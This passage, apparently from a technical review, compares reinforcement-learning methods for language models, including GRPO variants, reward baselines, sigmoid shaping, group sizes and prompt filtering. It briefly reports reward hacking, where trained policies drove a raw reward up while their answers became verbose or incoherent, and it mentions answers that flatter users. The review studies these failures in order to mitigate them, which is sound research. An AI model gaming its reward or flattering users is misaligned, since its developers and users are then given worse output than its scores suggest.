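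Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give the critic information that the policy does not have, such as the solution to a Sudoku. This information must be independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. The critic can therefore see a solution written in advance, but not feedback on the finished answer. In four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the informed critic led to higher training rewards than an ordinary one, with the largest gain on Sudoku. It also beat the group's mean in every comparison, though each experiment had only two or three runs. The gain came from less noisy updates, since knowing the solution does not change what training rewards.

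PPO often replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions from later in the response to reduce noise further. The critic's mistakes can then change the average update. For example, if the critic scores confident openings too highly, training can reinforce them even when the final answers are no better.

### Personalized GRPO

At Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, measure each reward against the past rewards of similar users. They argue that GRPO's normalisation favours majority preferences and suppresses those of minorities. Their method assigns each user to a cluster $u$ and keeps a running mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$ of the cluster's rewards. The advantage is

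$$A^u = \frac{r-\mu_u}{\sigma_u} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_u}\,A^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_u}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current group of answers. The formula thus rescales GRPO's advantage and adds the same correction to every answer in the group.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the cluster's past success rate is 60%. GRPO gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Rescaling changes these to +1.53 and −0.51, and the correction subtracts 0.71 from both, leaving +0.82 and −1.22.

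The researchers trained Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on MovieLens data to predict which film a user would watch next. They also trained Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B to write book reviews, music descriptions and reviews in the style of invented personas. When Qwen3-8B chose among four films, its accuracy was 65.77% with the new method and 63.79% with GRPO. In a separate comparison with the same data and model, the accuracies were 75.66% and 71.90%, and the paper does not explain why the two comparisons differ.

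### Does GRPO favour the majority?

The mean that GRPO subtracts cannot cause the problem in these experiments. Each group contains answers for one user and one prompt, so other users' rewards never enter the mean. Even a mean shared by all users would only add noise, as long as the prompt identifies the user.

The two methods differ in their scaling. After many rewards, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are almost constant, so the average update is the gradient of expected reward divided by $\sigma_u$. Prompts within a cluster therefore have the same relative weights as under subtraction alone, whereas GRPO divides by a different spread for each prompt. Dividing by $\sigma_u$ also gives more weight to clusters with less variable rewards. Neither formula corrects for unequal data, so a cluster with a tenth of the prompts still supplies about a tenth of the updates.

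Wang and colleagues support their claim with an example of three preference groups, with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. Under GRPO, the average sizes of their advantages are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. But if every prompt in a preference group has the stated pass rate, the group's mean and standard deviation match each prompt's, and the new formula gives the same values as GRPO.

The ablations show how much the clusters contribute. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served clusters.

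| Training on film prediction | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| One cluster for all users | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| Ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| Ten clusters, random labels | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| Twenty clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 |

Using a single cluster requires no information about users but still gives 1.1 of the 3.8 points gained with ten clusters. It also produces a smaller gap than ten clusters. Training with random labels should be nearly the same as training with a single cluster, because every random cluster has about the same average reward. Yet the two runs differ by 1 point in accuracy and 8 in the gap, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

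The remaining 2.7 points are hard to explain. If the clusters' success rates span 12.5 points, using their separate means can reduce the average squared advantage by at most about 2%. Rescaling also has little effect. Clusters with success rates of 78% and 66% have standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.47, so the method gives the easier cluster about 14% more weight, which hardly helps users who are difficult to predict. These figures come from the end of training, and the clusters may have differed more earlier on.

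Still, the clusters probably matter. As the researchers randomised more of the labels, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%, 74.3%, 73.9% and finally 72.0%. Five unrelated results would fall in that order by chance only once in 120 times. To find the cause, the researchers could apply the clusters' means and standard deviations separately, balance the amount of data per cluster and repeat each run.

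The writing tasks used graded rewards for similarity to a reference text. The method may help on these tasks because it no longer magnifies small reward differences within a group, which would benefit users whatever their preferences. Two AI judges preferred its texts to GRPO's in 50–56% of comparisons on music and 67–75% on books.

### Subtracting the reward of a reference answer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample $k$ answers to each prompt from the starting model and subtract their average reward:

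$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y^{\text{ref}}_j).$$

Subtracting the reward of fixed reference answers removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model can add to all scores for a prompt. By itself, this subtraction affects only noise, because the references stay fixed. ReMax requires less computation. It subtracts the reward of one answer, generated by always picking the current policy's most probable next token.

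Shen and colleagues argue that their subtraction also reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But errors in a right-or-wrong reward already shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad answers. If the reward model passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, that difference is 0.7 instead of 1, and subtracting a reference doesn't change it.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on four tasks. GPT-4 judged the results, and people settled ties and inconsistent verdicts. Contrastive rewards won more often than they lost against ordinary PPO, by margins of 6 to 28 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from rescaling, since the researchers also divided rewards by their running standard deviation. Suppose rewards have a spread of 2 between prompts and 1 within them, or 2.24 overall. Subtracting an accurate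 reference average for each prompt leaves a spread of about 1, so after the division, differences between answers are about 2.2 times as large as they would be without the subtraction. The KL penalty becomes relatively weaker if it is not rescaled too.

### Making large gains count for less

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a saturating function, $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which makes improvements count for less once an answer is well above the reference. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, raw Bradley–Terry scores multiply the odds of the better answer by 10, while the transformed scores multiply them by only 1.01.

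*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called "Preference as Reward", $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. This is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats the reference. The table shows how much this reward rises for a small gain in the raw score.

| Score relative to reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
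| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| +4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a sigmoid or log-sigmoid, moving the reference changes the credit for each improvement, unlike moving an ordinary baseline. A weak reference puts most answers on the flat part of either curve, where training barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones, as with win rates against a weak opponent. Training then concentrates on prompts where the model still loses to the reference. With a strong reference, the log-sigmoid behaves much like the raw reward, while the sigmoid gives little credit until an answer comes close to the reference.

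The strength of the reference can also change which strategy earns the higher average sigmoid reward. Suppose a steady strategy always scores 4 points below a strong reference, while a risky one scores 1 point below it half the time and 8 points below it otherwise. The steady strategy has the higher average score, but its average sigmoid reward is 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the risky one. If the reference is 8 points weaker, the steady strategy averages 0.98 and the risky one 0.75, so training favours the steady strategy. With a log-sigmoid reward, the steady strategy has the higher average in both cases.

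With several criteria, saturation can change the ranking of answers even when every score is fixed. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that beats the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores have equal totals, but adding the log-sigmoids favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The researchers used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, a demanding standard that the model could still reach.

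Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass through the data.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
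| Sigmoid, centred on reference answers | 70.8% |

The raw reward kept rising while the answers deteriorated into verbose or incoherent text. Saturation may not explain all of the sigmoid's success, since min–max rescaling has no saturating curve and did almost as well. Both methods also shrink rewards relative to the KL penalty, and a stronger penalty improved results with raw rewards too. During a second pass, however, the win rate fell with min–max rescaling but held up with the sigmoid, which supports the saturation explanation. The reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference also predicted real win rates poorly once the estimate exceeded about 80%, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference's.

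One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. Applying the sigmoid without a reference worked much worse.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent under GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it. For Qwen3-4B, it was 81% with the sigmoid and 84% without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps PPO mainly by keeping rewards within a range the critic can predict, and GRPO has no critic.

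GRPO also divides rewards by the group's spread, which undoes much of the saturation. If four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, their sigmoid rewards lie between 0.982 and 0.999. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its spread turns these into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so the group still produces a full-sized update. A developer who wants improvements far above the reference to count for little should therefore skip this division or use one divisor for the whole batch.

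## Experiments on prompt difficulty, group size and sampling

Researchers have tested many of these methods by training the same model several times and changing one thing at a time. The prompts and the number of answers per prompt affect how quickly a model learns and how many different problems it can solve. Whether rewards are scaled by the group's spread, by the batch's spread or not at all often makes little difference to accuracy. Most of the experiments used maths or code, where a program can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about how these methods affect honesty, tone or helpfulness.

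Accuracy on a single attempt can hide changes in behaviour. Coverage, often written pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one right answer in k attempts. Reliability here means the share with all k answers right. Suppose a consistent model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while an erratic model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With four attempts at each problem, the erratic model's expected coverage is 94% and its expected reliability is 6%, while the consistent model stays at 50% on both measures.

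### Dropping silent groups

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced dynamic sampling. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. This can require generating many extra answers. With eight answers per group, a prompt with a 10% pass rate produces a mixed group in 1.8 tries on average, while one with a 1% pass rate takes about 13 tries, or 104 answers.

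In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling improved performance on the hardest prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO but needed 3.5 times as many answers. The simulation compared methods after the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra answers. Every prompt took part in every step, so the simulation also seems to have resampled answers to the same prompts. This changes the prompts' relative weight in a way that DAPO's switch to new prompts does not.

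Dropping silent groups without replacing them takes less compute than replacing them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on 53,000 maths problems, using 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. They tracked accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted a curve to estimate each method's ceiling. Dropping silent groups raised the ceiling, but putting them back into the finished recipe, which included several other improvements, changed it by no more than the 0.02 margin of error.

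The filter may work partly by enlarging the updates. If 21 of 48 groups contribute no gradient, averaging over the other 27 instead of all 48 makes the update 1.8 times as large. The Adam optimiser removes some of this difference, and a well-tuned learning rate could produce much of the remaining increase without the filter.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward can still change a model's behaviour if they stay in the batch. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems that the model never solved. The rewards provided no signal, but the KL penalty still acted on the policy, and the length of the shortest answers collapsed. When they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, its answers grew longer, because every answer got −0.5 and a longer answer spreads that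 penalty over more tokens. Neither change in length helped the model solve the problems.

### Filtering by pass rate

Training only on very hard problems can make a model worse at easier ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several mixtures of 5,000 maths problems. The hard problems were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some may still have been solvable, since a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem will fail all 128 attempts about half the time. Training on the hard problems alone made the model substantially worse at easier ones. When half the mixture consisted of problems with pass rates of 30–60%, most of this loss disappeared and performance on hard problems fell only slightly. Adding problems with pass rates of 60–90% did not help, and sometimes hurt.

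Khatri and colleagues found that permanently dropping any prompt from training once its recorded pass rate reached 90% raised the estimated ceiling. Their held-out problems were a random sample of the same dataset, so widespread forgetting of easy problems should have lowered the score. Their result probably differs from the hard-only result because their model had already learned the problems they removed and kept practising on problems of medium difficulty, whereas the hard-only model had nothing easier to practise on.

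A developer can also keep the easy prompts but reduce their weight. *F-GRPO* (2026) tests a "focal" version of GRPO, which gives less weight to prompts that the model already solves often. For Qwen2.5-7B, average single-attempt accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 30.6% with GRPO to 32.1% with the focal version. Coverage in 32 attempts rose more, from 51.9% to 56.9%. However, the comparison used selected checkpoints from each run, so some of the difference may come from the selection.

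Researchers agree less about the order in which to present problems. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* favours moving weight from easier to harder prompts during training. Fatemi and colleagues propose the reverse, starting with hard problems to improve reasoning and then using problems that the model sometimes solves to shorten its answers. The two schedules have different goals, so both could be right.

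### How many answers to sample

Larger groups cost more, so a fair comparison has to fix the total number of answers. Cheng and colleagues divide this total into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times G \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of prompts per batch, $G$ is the number of answers per prompt and $M$ is the number of updates. With a fixed $C$ and $B_p$, doubling the group size halves the number of updates.

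Experiments on group size used about 120,000 GPU-hours across two Qwen models and one Llama model. Small groups did best when the compute budget was small, because the model received more updates. As the budget grew, the best group size increased and then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on easy problems, with 32 prompts per batch, groups of 512 eventually did best, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, the best size levelled off much earlier, and groups of 512 did worse than smaller ones because they used too many answers on problems that the model still could not solve.

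On easy problems, larger groups mainly improved reliability across four attempts. On hard ones, they mainly improved coverage, because a larger group was more likely to contain a rare right answer. For problems that the model had failed 128 times, larger groups improved coverage but lowered both reliability and average accuracy. For these problems, a developer who compared group sizes only by accuracy would choose a smaller group than one who wanted the model to solve at least a few of them.

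Cheng and colleagues explain the advantage of large groups in terms of interference between prompts, where an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. With the same total number of answers, groups of 128 left fewer problems at a pass rate of zero than groups of eight. But they also divided rewards by the group's spread, so changing the group size changed how much each prompt counted. With groups of eight, the formula described earlier gives a small gain at a pass rate of 1% 1.4 times as much credit as the same gain at 50%. With groups of 128, it gives about four times as much. This extra credit could partly explain why progress was more even across problems with large groups.

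Other studies found that small groups were good enough. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of two with groups of 16. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks, with coverage over 32 attempts in brackets.

| Model | Training problems | Untrained | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 18.1% (49.9%) | 33.4% (54.5%) | 34.3% (55.6%) |
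| Qwen 7B | MATH | 21.3% (52.4%) | 40.4% (57.8%) | 39.9% (56.2%) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | MATH | 33.3% (53.5%) | 42.2% (61.7%) | 43.8% (63.6%) |
| Qwen 1.5B | DAPO subset | 18.1% (49.9%) | 33.9% (55.1%) | 35.9% (55.6%) |
| Qwen 7B | DAPO subset | 21.3% (52.4%) | 41.7% (59.7%) | 42.9% (57.9%) |

In this comparison, the runs with groups of two used less compute than those with groups of 16, generating only an eighth as many answers and taking 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues report that the smaller groups retained 98.1% of the performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the models already had before training. Averaged over the table, accuracy rose by 15.9 points with groups of two and 17.0 points with groups of 16, so the smaller groups still achieved most of the improvement, about 94%, with far fewer answers.

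In a longer run with groups of two, Wu and colleagues replaced any group whose answers both earned the same reward, as DAPO does, because such groups give no learning signal. This run scored higher than one with groups of 16 and took less time. Some of the gain may come from the replacement, since it was not used with the groups of 16.

Coverage was more erratic than accuracy. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the DeepSeek model's coverage was 46.8% with groups of two and 56.4% with groups of 16. For Qwen 7B trained on MATH, it was 38.9% and 34.2%. The differences are about three problems for DeepSeek and one for Qwen, so they are weak evidence that small groups reduce diversity in one model and increase it in the other.

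Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed and tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per prompt. The estimated ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595, with no clear trend. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Compared with groups of four, larger groups made early training more stable but had no other benefit.

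Differences in budget and design help reconcile these results. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range of group sizes, and most of their gains from large groups appeared at high budgets. In their main comparison, larger groups also made the total batch larger, whereas Khatri and colleagues held it constant. When Khatri and colleagues did increase the total batch, from 512 to 2,048, the ceiling rose from 0.605 to 0.645, a larger change than any clear effect of group size. A larger total batch may therefore explain part of the benefit that Cheng and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because on easy problems adding answers per prompt helped much more than adding prompts. Cheng and colleagues also used training sets small enough for the model to see the same problems many times. With only 500 problems, groups of 512 led to overfitting.

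A developer with a small budget should therefore start with small groups and use the savings to run more updates. Large groups are more useful in long runs, or when the model can produce the behaviour to be reinforced but rarely does.

### Scaling by the group, by the batch or not at all

Several studies compared ways of scaling rewards in language models, and most found small differences. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues described earlier, dividing rewards by their spread within each prompt helped mainly while many problems remained unsolved.

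The Countdown study found the largest harm from the division, which reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 85% to 60% and its coverage in 32 attempts from 94% to 86%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 84% without the division and 86% with it. It isn't obvious why the extra weight on hard prompts would hurt only the smaller model, so that model's drop may reflect an unstable run more than a general harm from the division.

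Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch's spread and only subtracting on their 8-billion-parameter model. All three methods performed similarly, but the researchers chose the batch's spread because it did marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the company Mistral's reasoning model, also found no significant difference between the three methods in test scores or in how much answers lengthened during training.

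Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, dividing by the spread of rewards across the batch worked better than dividing by the spread within the group. In a separate test, they compared dividing by the batch's spread with not dividing at all. On easy problems, leaving out the division made training more stable and the model more accurate. As the model came to solve nearly all the easy problems, rewards became almost identical across the batch, so dividing by their spread enlarged every update. On hard problems, the spread stayed large and leaving out the division made little difference.

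Dividing by the batch-wide spread of rewards avoids favouring particular prompts but doesn't guarantee a sensible step size. A developer who trains on easy data should either drop the division or set a minimum for the divisor.

The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO also seems to have little effect on coverage. In two comparisons in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, the two methods had identical coverage in 256 attempts, 95.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. Their single-attempt accuracies differed by 0.7 points in both.

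### Difficulty groups for models that read images

A model that reads images can fail by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents Durian, a method that sorts prompts by both kinds of difficulty. It measures visual complexity by how many independent patterns account for the variation between patches of the image, and divides prompts into the simplest quarter, the middle half and the most complex quarter. It also sorts prompts by the model's confidence in its own answers.

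Each prompt keeps its own mean reward as the baseline, but all prompts in a class share one standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.75 under a shared standard deviation of 0.5. Durian then takes a weighted sum of the advantages from the two sortings and the ordinary GRPO advantage.

The Durian experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 2,100 geometry problems with eight answers per prompt. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.3% before training, 56.9% with GRPO and 59.2% with GRPO plus Durian. Adding Durian to DAPO raised the average from 57.3% to 59.3%. The paper's headline gain of 11.3% is relative to the untrained model, so it includes the effect of training without Durian.

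Even the 2-point gain over DAPO is probably too high. The researchers tried seven settings for the weights in the sum and reported the best score from any setting on each of the five benchmarks, but no single setting achieved all five scores. The averages for individual settings ranged from 58.1% to 58.8%, or 0.8 to 1.4 points above DAPO.

The main comparison also lacks a version that uses one spread for the whole batch. It would not sort anything by difficulty, but it would still stop near-unanimous groups from getting enlarged advantages. If it did as well as Durian, the measures of visual complexity and confidence would be unnecessary.

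### Temperature, diversity and stale answers

Temperature controls how much sampling favours the most probable options for each word, so it changes the comparison set even when the prompts, group size and reward stay the same. Suppose a problem comes down to one choice, and the policy picks the right option 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases this to 19%, and the chance of a silent group of eight falls from 43% to 19%. Lowering it to 0.7 reduces the chance of a right choice to 4% and increases the chance of a silent group to 71%.

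Raising the temperature makes mistakes more common when the right option is already the most probable, and a long solution has many places to go wrong. It also means the sampled answers no longer follow the policy's ordinary probabilities, so the developer has to correct for the difference or accept a changed objective. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 0.99, so their comparisons do not show which temperature is best.

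Another way to preserve diversity is to let a word's probability rise further in each round of updates. GRPO usually stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 1.2 times its value under the policy that generated the answer. A word at 50% can then rise to 60% in one round, but a rare word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28. In tests with this higher limit, instruction-tuned Qwen3 models kept more varied predictions and became more accurate, while models without instruction tuning changed little or got worse.

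A limit of 1.2 often restricted words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning, while a limit of 1.28 more often restricted common words such as "is" and "the". The best limit was 1.32 for the smaller model, the highest tested, and 1.28 for the larger one.

More varied predictions help learning when they put better answers into the group, but a general measure of randomness does not show whether they do. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost variety at almost the same rate, but the larger batch gave much better results on other benchmarks.

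Answers can also become stale because generating them takes a long time and the policy changes in the meantime. One common system generates enough answers for eight updates before making any of them, so the last update uses answers from a policy that is seven updates old. Khatri and colleagues compared this with a system that generates answers continuously and switches to the newest parameters as soon as they are available, even mid-answer. The continuous system learned much faster and reached a similar or slightly higher ceiling. It worked equally well with training allowed to run up to four or eight updates ahead of generation.

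*Magistral* also found a limit to how stale the answers used in training could be. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths performed worse when the developers split each batch of answers into more than two updates.

Numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can matter as much as the age of the answers. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In their finished recipe, which used a more robust training loss, the same change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. A study that compares sampling methods without controlling for such mismatches could easily attribute their effects to the sampling method.

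### Honesty, tone and helpfulness

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy in maths and code, but the arithmetic of sampling applies to any behaviour. If a model admits ignorance in 1% of its answers, a group of eight answers contains at least one admission 8% of the time, and a group of 128 does 72% of the time. Larger groups can therefore make it easier to reinforce rare honest answers, provided that the reward credits honesty.

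The finding that scaling makes little difference does not carry over to rewards from judges. Judges usually give graded scores for honesty, tone and helpfulness, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge tiny differences between those scores. A test with only right and wrong answers might also miss the overconfidence that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* traced to this division.

Filters that drop groups whose answers all get the same score are also hard to transfer to judges with a fine scale. Such a judge seldom gives every answer the same score, so the filter would drop almost no groups, even when the differences are noise. A developer could instead drop groups with a small spread of scores, but this would remove prompts on which every answer flatters the user as well as those on which every answer is frank, so the filter could hide a fault that the whole group shares.

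Reliability is a more relevant measure of honesty than coverage, because a user who sees one answer gains nothing from an honest answer the model might have given on another attempt. Cheng and colleagues' results on easy problems suggest that larger groups might help a usually honest model become honest almost every time, but they trained models only on maths.

A few benchmarks come closer to measuring these other qualities. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, *F-GRPO* raised single-attempt accuracy from 32.1% to 34.0% and coverage in 32 attempts from 60.9% to 65.5%. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread images or rely on false assumptions about them, accuracy was 64.6% before training, 69.8% with GRPO and 72.9% with Durian. These tests still have right answers, and they do not measure whether advice is useful, whether its tone suits the user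 or whether the model admits doubt.
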